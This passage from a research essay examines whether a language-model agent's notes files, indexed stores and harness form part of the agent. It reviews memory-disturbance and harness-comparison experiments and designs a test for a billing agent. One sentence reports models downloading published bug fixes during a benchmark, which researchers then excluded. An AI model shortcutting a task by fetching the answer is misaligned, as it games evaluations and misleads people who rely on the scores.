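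That pass is weaker than it looks, because learners with 400 weights and no path happened to do worse than those with 256. Among learners with 256 weights, the path raised the average by 757, which is 1.4 times the standard error of the difference. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 1.6. So the experiment doesn't show that learners of the same size do worse without the path, which the definition requires. Martin says in the talk that the fading path approximately satisfies the definition "in a few cases". The landmarks' pass is doubtful for the same reason.

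### Stores with an index

A learner in the grid sees the path simply by standing on it. An agent with a large store has to find the right page first, and how hard that is depends on how the store is organised. Mainen (2026), in *The Library Theorem*, treats the context window as a single page, so that the model can read only one page of the store at each step. If the store has N pages in no known order, finding an item takes (N + 1)/2 reads on average. If it has an index in which each page points to b others, finding an item takes at most

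⌈log_b N⌉ + 1

reads, where the brackets mean rounding up. With b = 10, a store of 1,000 pages needs about 500 reads without the index and 4 with it. For a million pages, the figures are about 500,000 and 7. The advantage grows further if the agent adds to its store as it works. Over T steps of adding a page and looking something up, the total reading grows roughly as T² without an index and as T log T with one.

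Mainen tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, to find the value that went with a given key. The store had ten items per page, and the keys and values were random, so the model could not already know the answers. Without an index, the model read a median of 3 pages when the store had 50 items and 21 pages when it had 500. With an index, it read one page at both sizes. The text processed grew faster than the number of pages read, because every step sends the whole conversation to the model again. Searching without an index used 1.5 times as much text as searching with one at 50 items, and 154 times as much at 2,000.

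Mainen also shuffled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages. At 500 items, accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, so the model was relying on the index. How many reads an index saves also depends on the model. When Mainen sorted the pages but provided no index, GPT-4o-mini needed 21 reads at 500 items. The more capable GPT-5.4 needed only 5, because it could repeatedly halve the range of pages it had to search. The index therefore saved GPT-4o-mini 20 reads and GPT-5.4 only 4.

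A model that already knows the answer may not use its memory store. Mainen gave GPT-4o-mini a store of one-sentence encyclopedia facts about English words, with a two-level index that listed the sections and then the pages in each section. Accuracy was 90% with 100 facts but 27% with 200. In 22 of the 30 trials with 200 facts, the model used up its text allowance, and in most trials it never opened a page of facts. Mainen attributes this to the model generating answers from its training instead of following the index.

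Familiarity alone can't explain the failure, because the model scored 100% on the same 200 facts with a one-level index. It also had no trouble with a store in which each item's value was its own number, such as 247 for item 247, even though it could have guessed every answer. The failure seems to require both familiar content and a longer lookup procedure. Mainen reports it only for GPT-4o-mini, so newer models may not behave this way.

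Mainen argues that a model with an indexed file system is a new cognitive system, rather than just a model with a tool, but only if the model treats the store as the authority. The billing agent might not meet this condition with the date library's manual. If its model remembers the library from training, it may write the function call without consulting the manual. The company database is more likely to meet the condition, because the model cannot have learned the company's private payment terms in training and has to look them up.

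### Whether a path is memory

Martin and colleagues also argue that their paths meet three philosophical criteria for memory from Sims and Kiverstein's *Externalized memory in slime mould and the extended (non-neuronal) mind* (2021): a memory must be useful for making decisions, it must be able to change, and some process must select what is relevant. The paths are useful because learners reach the goal more often with them. The fading path changes as the learner moves. Learning selects what is relevant by gradually favouring moves that lead to the goal.

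Sims and Kiverstein argue that slime mould, a single-celled organism without a brain, has an external memory. It leaves a trail of slime as it crawls and usually avoids places where it finds slime. Reid (2023) describes an experiment in *Thoughts from the forest floor* in which the mould had to escape a U-shaped trap to reach food. In some dishes, the experimenters had coated the whole surface with slime so the mould could not pick out its own trail. Sims reports in *Memories without brains* that it then took ten times as long. This is a good control because the mould still leaves a trail, but one that no longer carries any information. As with the paths in the grid, the benefit depends on the task. Reid reports that the trail helped in open mazes and simple labyrinths but not in complex ones, where avoiding its own slime kept the mould from backing out of dead ends.

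The criteria do little to separate memory from other useful things. Anything that helps a learner is useful for its decisions, and the learner selects information through its own weights whatever it is looking at. The landmarks meet both criteria as well as the paths do, although a diamond on the floor records nothing about where the learner has been. Only the requirement that a memory can change would exclude the fixed drawings, which a learner can read but not alter. Martin and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that the criteria may need refining because the fixed drawings still produced an external memory effect. That is a weak reason, since the criteria were supposed to determine whether the effect is memory.

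Martin and colleagues also cite Michaelian's *Is external memory memory?* (2012), but the paper concludes that it is not. Michaelian points out that constant access to a record is not enough to make it memory, because a person could have constant access to someone else's notebook. More importantly, human memory may have evolved largely for imagining what could happen next, whereas a notebook is for keeping information exactly as it was. Michaelian adds that a notebook could still be part of a mind without being memory. Whether the billing agent's notes are memory is therefore a separate question from whether they are a constituent.

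A slime mould may also come across a trail that another mould left. Sims thinks the memory then belongs to whichever mould uses it, and *Slime Mould and Philosophy* (Sims 2024) argues that a memory need not result from learning. Sims compares such trails to maps and manuals that other people wrote, but warns against pushing the comparison too far. If we applied it to software, the date library's manual would become the billing agent's memory whenever the agent used it. That may be acceptable in an account of memory, but it doesn't help us decide where the agent's boundary is.

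### The stranger's road sign

A road sign saves a driver from having to remember the way, even if a stranger painted it and the driver will never pass it again. Few people would call the sign part of the driver. The fixed paths in the grid were like that sign, because the experimenters drew them before the learners arrived. One of these fixed paths gave the largest saving, while the path that learners made themselves gave some of the weakest evidence of any saving. If we ranked candidates by how much capacity they save, the stranger's sign would come before the learner's own trail, and the company database would probably come before the notes file, which holds far less.

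Martin's talk gives a simple argument for counting the capacity an agent saves by using its environment as memory. The argument assumes that reaching a goal takes a fixed amount of capacity, which can come only from the agent or its environment. If an agent reaches the goal with less, the environment must have supplied the rest. But a path may also make the task easier, since following a line takes less memory than knowing a route. Similarly, a ramp reduces the leg strength a person needs to reach a doorway without making their legs stronger.

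The company could try a similar measurement by comparing a small model that has the notes with larger models that do not. This might work for the reminder about the test setting, because a better model might infer the setting from the error messages. It would not work for the payment terms if the agent had no other way to find them. The learners in the grid could discover everything by exploring, but making a model larger does not give it a private fact it has never seen, so the saving in model size would have no limit.

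A more practical measure is how many extra steps the agent needs to find something out again without its notes. If it needs twelve to rediscover the test setting, the reminder saves twelve steps a session. The company could use this number to estimate how much the agent depends on its notes and how unfair it would be to test the agent on a clean machine. But the saving would be the same if a programmer had written the reminder. To decide whether the notes are a constituent of the agent, the company also needs to know whether the agent's own work changes what it later reads. It does with the notes but not with the database.

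## Experiments that disturb the memory of language-model agents

Logs cannot show whether an agent's notes affect what it does, so experimenters have to change the notes and see whether the agent behaves differently. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, did this to measure *experience faithfulness*, which is how far an agent's behaviour causally depends on the experience it receives. They tested four agent frameworks that learn by storing past experience while the model's weights stay fixed, using nine environments that included maths problems, simulated housework and shopping websites.

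### Changing records and summaries

The agents store experience as records and summaries. A record is a step-by-step log of an earlier successful attempt. In one record, the agent is asked whether Fleetwood Sheppard or George William Whitaker died first, looks up each man, and answers correctly. A summary is a general lesson a model has drawn from such logs, for example to look up a person's exact name when search results are ambiguous.

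Zhao and colleagues disturbed these stores in six ways:

| Disturbance | What the agent receives | What worse performance would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | No stored experience, and no heading to introduce it | Having the store helps |
| Empty | The heading, such as "Here are some examples:", with nothing under it | The text under the heading matters |
| Shuffle (records only) | The same steps in random order | The order of the steps matters |
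| Corrupt (summaries only) | The summary with error markers in place of some words | The agent needs a coherent summary |
| Replace | Experience from an unrelated task, or a remark such as that literature has various genres | The experience has to be relevant |
| Fill (summaries only) | Strings of symbols | The summary has to mean something |

Emptying the memory section leaves its heading in the prompt, while removal deletes the heading too, so emptying acts as a placebo. The heading implies that the agent has useful experience, and this alone might change how the agent works. If an agent does worse after removal but not after emptying, the memory section's benefit came from the heading or the layout of the prompt.

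Disturbing the records usually did a lot of harm. The clearest figures come from a team of agents that shared a memory and did 134 simulated household tasks using Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The team completed 78.4% of the tasks with its memory intact. When Zhao and colleagues replaced its curated example records with irrelevant ones, it completed 47.8%, or 41 fewer tasks. When they filled its summaries with symbols, it completed 77.6%, one task fewer than with its memory intact.

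Some of the loss of 41 tasks may have occurred because irrelevant records misled the agents, not just because useful records were missing. Emptying the records that the agents had collected themselves led to a loss of only nine tasks, or 6.8 percentage points. Because emptying records is a different disturbance from replacing them, this smaller loss does not show that an agent's own records matter less than curated ones.

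The ReasoningBank framework stores only summaries, so Zhao and colleagues could use it to check whether the records had been drawing the agent's attention away from the summaries. Removing the summaries lowered success on all four kinds of website they tested. But success changed little when they corrupted the summaries, replaced them with irrelevant remarks or filled them with symbols, and it sometimes rose slightly. Meaningless text in the same place therefore helped almost as much as the real summaries.

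The corrupted summaries are the weakest part of this evidence because, in the published example, error markers replace only a few words and the advice is still easy to follow. The irrelevant remarks and the symbols are more convincing because they leave no advice.

A memory store can therefore raise an agent's scores even when the agent doesn't use the store's content. If the billing company only compared its agent with and without the notes file, it could mistake the effect of having some text in the prompt for the effect of six months of notes. Kang and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation, because they removed the persona and memories without trying meaningless text in their place.

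### Why agents neglect summaries

One of the three causes Zhao and colleagues give is that a model may already know enough to do the task. They gave an agent two sets of 100 questions, each question requiring several facts. With its experience intact, the agent answered 62 correctly in the first set and 48 in the second. After they disturbed its records, it scored 63 to 65 on the first set and 43 to 47 on the second. Disturbing the summaries gave almost the same ranges. With 100 questions, differences this small could easily be chance. The agent's experience was of little use here, whether stored as records or summaries. Similarly, the billing agent's notes would seem useless if the company tested it only on bugs that any good programmer could fix without them.

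Another cause is that summaries are often vague or wrong for the situation. Zhao and colleagues looked at tasks that an agent completed without summaries but failed with them. On a shopping site, 45% of one model's failures of this kind happened because a lesson distracted the agent with a different task. Another 32% came from relying on incorrect assumptions about the site, and 23% from jumping to conclusions. In one case, a customer asked how much refund to expect for a cancelled order. The agent followed a stored lesson not to open an order's details if the total was already visible, and gave the wrong amount, $2,126.32. Without the lesson, it opened the order and found the correct amount, $365.42.

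This case is some evidence against the claim that agents ignore their summaries, because here the agent followed one. If lessons help on some tasks and hurt on others, the average score may stay the same even though the agent acts differently. An unchanged success rate is therefore weak evidence that the content has no effect.

The remaining cause is a bias in how models process their prompts. Zhao and colleagues estimated how strongly each part of the prompt influenced the output at each layer of the model. Summaries had little influence at any layer, records had a moderate influence, and the steps the agent had already taken on the current task had by far the most influence in the later layers. This supports the view that models neglect summaries, but they measured only the prompt just before the agent's last action. A summary that shaped the agent's plan at the start could have little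 direct influence by then, because its effects would already be in the steps taken.

Larger models did better overall but were not consistently more sensitive to their summaries, even when they had written the summaries themselves. The comparison covered six models from one family, with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, all much weaker than the best current models. Tests on stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave similar results.

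### The same score by a different route

Many programmers give coding agents a context file of project instructions, which the harness loads at the start of a session. It is much like the billing agent's notes file, but the agent usually does not write it. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code and Codex on 17 real programming tasks, two of which only Codex attempted. The agents worked without a context file, with the whole file in the prompt, or with a set of project documents they could open when needed. Claude Code passed 24 of 45 attempts without the file, 25 with it and 25 with the documents. Codex passed 30 of 51 without the file, 29 with it and 27 with the documents.

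But the file may have changed how Claude Code worked. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. There, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt without the file, 2.44 times with it in the prompt, and 1.67 times when it could consult the same text on demand. The time per attempt fell by about 24%. Khatri noticed this pattern only after the experiment, and one of the four tasks with usable counts went slightly against it, so it could be chance. Codex took about the same time in every condition.

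The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect on success. Khatri's simulations suggest that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point difference, and that detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take 120 to 200 tasks. Many tasks were too easy or too hard for any file to change the outcome. The borderline tasks differed between agents. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six were borderline for only one of them.

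*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) similarly reports that coding agents tended to follow the instructions in context files, which raised costs, but that their accuracy did not improve significantly. The paper suggests that such files may help more in projects with little other documentation. If so, the reason would be that a file adds little when the agent can find the same information elsewhere in the project.

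Khatri examined attempts that almost passed and found that the agents lacked skill, not facts about the project. One agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but wrote code that retried after the login failed, a mistake that a file of house rules would not have fixed. The billing agent's reminder about the test setting is different because it supplies a fact the agent might not guess. Khatri leaves open whether a file of such facts would raise the success rate.

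### Memory that is fast enough

Having read Clark and Chalmers' conditions partly as a requirement of speed, Khan and Lipizzi work out how many lookups an agent can afford. Suppose one reasoning step takes time r, one lookup takes time c, and memory may use at most a share β of the total time. If the agent makes f lookups per step, then

fc ≤ β(r + fc),

so the greatest number of lookups it can afford per step is

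f_max = β/(1 − β) × r/c.

If each step lasts one second and memory lookups can take up 10% of that time, an agent can make about 950 lookups per step when the store is inside its own program and fast local software searches it. When the store is on a distant server and a separate network service prepares each query, a lookup takes about 312 milliseconds, so the agent can make only about one every three steps.

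Khan and Lipizzi treat this speed requirement as a condition for *working memory*, the information an agent has at hand while it reasons. Finding a page in Otto's notebook takes longer than a step of thought, so they class the notebook as long-term memory. A slow store can therefore fail the requirement and still be part of the agent. The formula also omits a delay that matters for most coding agents. When a model requests a lookup with a tool call, the harness must run the model again to use the answer, however fast the store is. Only ordinary code that consults the store without involving the model benefits fully from its speed.

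To test whether speed affects what an agent does, Khan and Lipizzi gave two small OpenAI models 24 security alerts, in four turns of six. Twelve were reworded repeats of earlier alerts. The models could see only their last four exchanges, not the work before them. For each alert, the model chose whether to investigate or to skip it as a repeat. Before each investigation, code checked a store to see whether the agent had already done it. These lookups could take at most 100 milliseconds in total per turn. Once too little time remained for another lookup, the remaining investigations went ahead unchecked. The conditions below differed only in the delay added to each lookup.

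| Added delay | Lookups that fitted into a run | Redundant investigations, GPT-5-nano | Redundant investigations, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8–9 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

These are averages over five sets of alerts. The difference between no delay and 110 milliseconds is as statistically clear as a comparison of five runs with five can be. But the time limit guarantees much of this result. A 110-millisecond lookup always exceeds the 100-millisecond limit, so the slowest condition amounts to having no store. Without the limit, a slow store would have delayed the agent but prevented just as many repeats, because the lookups returned the same answers at every speed.

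The models recognised about five of the twelve repeats on their own, and the store caught the other seven when the code could reach it. The agent did not need constant access to the store. When Khan and Lipizzi put the store's contents into the prompt once at the start of each turn, the average number of redundant investigations was only 0.6 for one model and 0.4 for the other. This method can miss repeats that arrive within the same turn. The harness loads the billing agent's notes in much the same way, which should be enough for anything the agent settled in an earlier session.

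### Available is not the same as consulted

In another of Khan and Lipizzi's experiments, a user planning a trip stated five requirements, such as vegetarian food, and later asked the agent to list them. The agent could see only the last four messages, so the requirements were out of view by then. Khan and Lipizzi ran each condition five times with each of four models:

| Condition | Requirements recalled, out of 5 (range of the models' averages) |
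|---|---|
| No store | 0 |
| No store, but the agent knows that its history is short | 0 |
| No store, but the agent restates every requirement in each reply | 5 |
| A store that the model can write to and read | 3.6–4.8 |
| The same store, with code that blocks duplicate entries | 4.8–5.0 |

The store never lost anything, but the agents used it badly. They saved between 7 and 17 items, often the same requirement in different words, and read the store only once, at the end. That read returned at most eight items, and duplicates took up some of the slots. Every requirement that an agent missed was in the store but not among the items it read. Blocking duplicates fixed most of these failures, although the agents still read the store only once.

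Khan and Lipizzi offer this as a counterexample to the idea that a fast store is automatically part of an agent's working memory. A fast store is available to the agent, but the agent consults it only if the developer has built the loop that way. In the security experiment, code consulted the store before every investigation for as long as time allowed, and the agent acted on the answer. Khan and Lipizzi say this arrangement meets Clark and Chalmers' conditions, but they do not say the same of the travel agent's store.

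The travel agents relied completely on what they read. In every run with the store, the requirements in the final answer were exactly those in the items that the read returned. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite for summaries. The results probably differ because the travel requirements were specific and the agents had no other source for them, whereas a model can often manage without general advice about searching websites. On this evidence, we should expect the billing agent to use a note about payment terms more reliably than one advising it to test carefully.

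Consulting a memory store more often does not always help. *Rethinking Experience Utilization in Self-Evolving Language Model Agents* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received stored experience once at the start, at every step, or when they asked for it while reasoning. Across four frameworks and seven models, the agents that could ask did best in nearly every setting. They asked more often on demanding tasks and when the model was less certain what to write next. Withholding the experience at the moments they had chosen lowered their performance, and supplying it at random moments did not help as much. The number of times an agent consults a store would therefore be a poor measure of how well the store is integrated into the agent.

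### Testing one memory at a time

A notes file may contain one line that the agent relies on and fifty that it ignores, so a test of the whole file can hide what matters. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tests each memory separately. The model answers a question with no memory, with one memory, and with an altered version of that memory. If s is the score of an answer, then

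utility = s(with the memory) − s(without it),

stability = s(with the memory) − s(with the altered version).

The method keeps a memory only if its utility is positive and its stability is not negative. Srivastava tested it on 87 questions about long conversations, with memories that were useful, irrelevant or deliberately misleading. On a scale from 0 to 1, useful memories raised the score by 0.307 on average. Irrelevant ones lowered it by 0.009 and misleading ones by 0.033. The misleading memories may have done so little harm partly because the model usually failed without any memory, so its score could not fall much further.

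Answers based on the method's chosen memories scored 0.846, only slightly more than the 0.839 from an ordinary search for memories similar to the question. The difference in safety was larger, as the method selected none of the 54 misleading memories and the ordinary search selected 53. But the method used labels that marked harmful memories and compared its trial answers with the correct ones, and an agent at work has neither the labels nor the correct answers. A company testing its own agent does know the correct answers, so utility is more practical for testing an agent than for running one.

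Testing memories one at a time also misses how they interact, as the example of the two coins shows. If two notes help only when the agent has both, each will have zero utility by itself. If a company instead deletes one line at a time from a full notes file, two lines that contain the same fact will both seem useless, because deleting either one changes nothing.

The stability figures are harder to interpret. Altering a useful memory lowered the score by only 0.027 on average. This small drop is reassuring if only the wording changed, but worrying if the meaning changed, because the model would then have made little use of the memory's content. Experimenters should therefore test the two kinds of change separately.

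### What experimenters can and cannot change

Experimenters have far more control over an agent's memory than over a brain's. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. In mice, researchers can label the neurons that were active during learning and later switch them on or off. In people and monkeys, electrical stimulation and drugs usually affect much larger areas. In a language-model system, researchers can separately change the weights, the temporary activity inside the network, the text in the context window or an external store, then rerun the same task.

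Salehjahromi and colleagues list three things that nobody can yet do in either brains or language models:

- delete one memory without changing related knowledge;
- guarantee that a change has no unintended effects;
- trace the whole causal path from one stored representation to complex behaviour.

A notes file avoids part of the first problem, because an experimenter can delete exactly one line and later restore it. But deleting the line may not delete the information, since the agent may also have put the test setting in a code comment, or its model may be able to infer it. The other two problems remain. Changing a line about invoice tests could affect how the agent runs other tests, and nobody can trace the line's influence all the way through the model.

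Salehjahromi and colleagues recommend checking whether a change affects only its target, applies to similar cases, lasts, and can be reversed. They also warn that a component with a strong causal effect does not necessarily store the memory, since it may be one step in a process spread over many components. In the billing agent's harness, for example, turning off the code that loads the notes might have the same effect as deleting them, although that code contains none of the information in the notes.

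### A test for the billing agent's notes

The company could base its experiment on the reminder about the invoice tests. Suppose the tests accept two settings, A and B, but only one works at a time. Nothing in the code or the database shows which, and the wrong one produces an error. An agent without the reminder has to guess, then correct itself if it guesses wrong.

The company would run many copies of the system, each starting with a fresh context window. It would keep the model, sampling settings, harness, standing instructions, billing code, database, saved web pages and bug list the same in every condition. The main measure would be the setting the agent uses in its first test command, before an error message can correct it. The company should also count the steps and full test runs and record whether the agent fixed the bug, because the notes might affect how the agent works without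 affecting whether it fixes the bug.

The first part of the test asks whether the content of the notes guides what the agent does:

| Notes that the agent receives | What the comparison is for |
|---|---|
| The original file, in two separate batches of runs | To find out how much the agent varies by chance |
| The file with the setting chosen by coin toss, A or B | To see whether the agent follows the content |
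| The original file with the reminder reworded | To check that meaning matters more than wording |
| The heading with nothing under it | To measure the effect of the heading alone |
| Notes of the same length from an unrelated project | To measure the effect of having any text there |
| No file and no heading | To measure the total effect of the notes |

If the first command uses the setting in the notes in 89 of 100 copies, and mismatches are equally common for A and B, the notes provide about half a bit of information about the agent's choice. If the command matches the notes in only 50 copies, the notes provide none. Because the coin toss decides what the notes contain, matching more often than chance shows that the notes influenced the choice. Detecting this influence should take far fewer tasks than the 120 to 200 that Khatri estimates for detecting a modest change in success.

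The company should also repeat the coin-toss comparison with automatic loading turned off and the file still in its usual place. If the agent opens the file before its first test and follows it, the model is retrieving the notes without the harness loading them. If it guesses instead, the notes work as memory only when the harness loads them.

The second part asks whether the agent's own work reaches its later actions through the notes:

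1. On Monday, a coin toss decides which setting works in each copy. The agent fixes a bug, discovers the setting and may record it.
2. The company saves the notes and restores everything else to its original state.
3. In half the copies, it swaps notes between a copy where A worked and one where B worked.
4. On Friday, the agent starts a new session with a different bug, and the company records its first test command.

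If the agent follows the notes it now has, even when they came from another copy, the notes carried the information from Monday to Friday. If it follows what worked in its own copy on Monday despite the swap, something else carried the information, such as a file the company forgot to restore. If the agent never recorded the setting, the notes cannot have carried it.

The company should count the notes as integrated if the agent follows their content well beyond chance, unrelated text does not have the same effect, and the agent's Friday choices follow the swapped notes. Meeting Rupert's standard as well would require similar results when the agent writes tests and documentation, using lines relevant to that work. If the notes raise the agent's success rate but unrelated text raises it just as much, the file is helpful but not integrated. The company database would probably pass the first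 part of the test, because the agent should follow a change in the payment terms. It would fail the second, because nothing the agent does on Monday changes the database.

A negative result is informative only if the notes could have made a difference, so the tasks must require the setting. A positive result has the same problem as the tests of control, because the billing code, which the agent edits on Monday and reads on Friday, might also pass both parts. The code and the notes differ in purpose. The company needs the code whether or not the agent ever works on it again, while the notes are useful mainly because they help the agent with later work. The company has to draw this distinction itself, since the results will not show it.

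## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

Researchers can test how much the harness affects an agent's behavior by running the same model on the same tasks in several harnesses, much as they can change an agent's notes to see whether the notes guide what it does. If the results hardly differ, describing the agent as its model leaves out little. If they differ a lot, knowing the model is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

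### What the experiments compare

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, define an agent as a pair (m, h), where m is a model and h is a harness. The harness consists of three procedures, C, U and T. At each step,

c = C(s), a ~ m(c), (o, s′) ~ U(s, a),

where s is the current state and "~" means that chance plays a part. C builds the text c that the model sees, and the model responds with an action a. U carries out the action, collects the result o and produces the next state s′. The loop repeats until T stops it. In the billing agent, C loads the top of the notes file, U runs the tests and T ends the turn.

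This definition makes the harness part of the agent but doesn't settle whether the notes are, because the state includes all files, both the notes and the billing code. The experiments don't settle it either, because each run happens in a sandbox that hides every other run, and the agent has no notes from earlier work.

To find out how much the harness matters, Wang and colleagues divide each score into five parts:

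score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + rerun variation.

The model effect is how far a model's average score across all the harnesses is from the overall average. The harness effect is how far a harness's average score across all the models is from that same overall average. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular model and harness do together than those two effects would predict. Rerun variation is the difference between runs with nothing changed.

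When an experiment changes the harness, everything else has to stay the same, including what the agent can access. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) gave agents real bugs from open-source software to fix. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access, since a harness with better web access could have scored higher just by finding more of the published fixes.

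### Evidence for large effects

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between models of similar ability. They ran three models with three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The minimal harness had no retries, checks or history compression. The improved one added retries and history compression, and the full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

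| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Zhang and colleagues found that changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model. This ratio depends heavily on what they compared. They chose three models that were close together on a leaderboard, and one of their harnesses lacked features that most products have. They do not claim that the ratio holds generally.

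Changing the harness reversed which model scored higher in six of the nine comparisons, which covered every pair of models in every pair of harnesses. But three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one attempt out of 200.

Starace (2026) published predictions and an analysis plan for *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* before collecting any data. The experiment gave five models three attempts at each of 139 questions for general assistants, which involve browsing and reading files. One of the three harnesses let the model alternate between reasoning and acting. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. The third made the model write a complete plan before it could use any tools.

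On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher in its best harness than in its worst. The gap falls to 14 points if attempts spoiled by a software fault are counted as wrong rather than excluded. The gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points. Among Anthropic's three models, the most capable one gained the most from a better harness on the harder questions, contrary to Starace's prediction that the harness would matter less to more capable models.

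Some of the 28-point gap may come from differences in tools rather than from how the harness organises the work. The harness that alternated between reasoning and acting had a web browser, while the other two had web search and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that this complicates the comparison. The gap between the best and worst of three harnesses also tends to overstate the harness's effect, because chance alone would produce some gap.

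*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and gives the clearest examples of two models swapping rank when the harness changes. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands, a harness designed for models from many companies. In PI, a minimal harness with four tools, Claude scored 30 points lower than GPT, so someone who tested both models only in OpenHands would have chosen the wrong one for PI.

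Models did not always do best in their own company's harness. Claude did best in Anthropic's Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but GPT never did best in OpenAI's Codex.

### Evidence for small effects

Liu and Han asked whether changing the harness alters the results more than running the same harness again. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun switched 13% of outcomes between pass and fail. Changing the harness also switched 13%, while changing the model switched 26%. These figures are medians over many pairs of runs.

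The agents also edited much the same files after a change of harness, even though the harnesses gave the model different tools. Liu and Han compared the sets of files edited in two runs, on a scale where 1 means identical sets. The similarity was 0.80 when they repeated a run unchanged, 0.79 when they changed the harness and 0.74 when they changed the model.

Liu and Han compared harnesses on 445 other tasks from the same benchmark, and in eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses they could rule out a true gap of more than 5 points. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points. The harness had a larger effect on cost. One model cost three to four times as much to run in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest, without solving detectably more tasks.

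There were exceptions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, but 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. The Qwen result is probably due to how the harnesses handled responses that reached the length limit. Claude Code asked the model to continue, and OpenCode did not. OpenCode lost 33 attempts that ended at the limit.

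*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found small differences between harnesses on much longer tasks, in which agents had 2 to 12 hours to improve a working but deliberately inefficient program or model. It compared Claude Code, OpenCode and each model developer's own harness, using three models and 36 tasks. The models ranked in the same order in every harness. A model's best score from three runs differed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of three runs varied more, and for Kimi-K2.7-Code it was 0.055 higher in the developer's harness than in Claude Code. The harness therefore affected how reliably a model reached a good solution more than how good its best solution was.

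*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benefit of an elaborate harness can shrink as models improve. The study compared OpenCode with the simpler mini-SWE-agent on 300 software bugs. OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 percentage points (about 18 bugs) with the weakest of five Qwen models to 2.67 points (8 bugs) with the strongest, though variation between runs might explain that drop. With the strongest DeepSeek model, the lead was 0.6 points.

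When agents had to write a whole program from scratch, however, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. Hu and colleagues suggest that weaker models could not make use of the more complicated harness, and that models may need less help with bug fixing because developers have trained them heavily on it.

### Why the results differ

The table compares five of these experiments. The last column shows the difference between one model's scores with its best and worst harnesses, on a 100-point scale.

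| Experiment | Tasks | Harnesses compared | Runs of each pair | Variation for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 software bugs | Three made for the experiment, from minimal to full | 2 | 8.5–13 |
| Starace | 139 assistant questions | Three ways of organising the work, one with different tools | 3 | Up to 23, or 28 without spoiled attempts |
| Li, Zhou and colleagues | 63 command-line tasks | Four or five, mostly finished products | 1 | 6–27 |
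| Liu and Han | 445 software bugs | Three finished products | 1 or 2 | 2–9 |
| Li, Yang and colleagues | 36 research tasks | Two or three finished products | 3 | 2 for GPT-5.5, 5.5 for Kimi |

Zhang and colleagues used the same benchmark as Liu and Han, so the type of task can't explain much of the difference between their results. Much of it probably comes from what each study counted as a harness. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of adding retries, checks and a compressed history to a harness that had none of them. Liu and Han compared finished products whose developers had already dealt with most of the problems that stop an agent from working. The results are compatible because a harness can matter a great deal even if the choice between two good ones matters little.

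The number of runs and tasks also affects how much to trust a difference. In Liu and Han's second run of one model on the 445 tasks, mini-SWE-agent scored a statistically significant 3.4 points below OpenCode. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant. With only 45 tasks, they would detect a true difference of 13 points about half the time.

Some of the disagreement over how much the harness matters comes from differences between tasks. Wang and colleagues tested five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, running each model-harness pair three times. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between model and harness for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. For questions about a patient history too long for one context window, the harness and the interaction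 together accounted for 40%.

The same component can be essential for one task and harmful for another. Wang and colleagues built a harness in which they could switch off one mechanism at a time. When they stopped it from summarising old history, a Qwen model's success rate on tasks in hospital web portals fell by 39 points. In 67 of 72 runs, the history had outgrown the model's context window. But when Hu and colleagues added a similar mechanism to a harness for writing whole programs, scores fell by 4.86 points for one model and 3.85 for another, apparently because the compressed history left out details that the models needed later.

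For very small models, the harness can determine whether the agent produces anything. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five harnesses, including one they had developed. In 127 of 357 usable runs, the agent produced none of the required files, although 85 of those 127 runs ended without reporting an error. When they removed the rule in their own harness that blocks repeated actions, the smallest model's score fell by 0.411 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it produced no files for eight of the 18 tasks.

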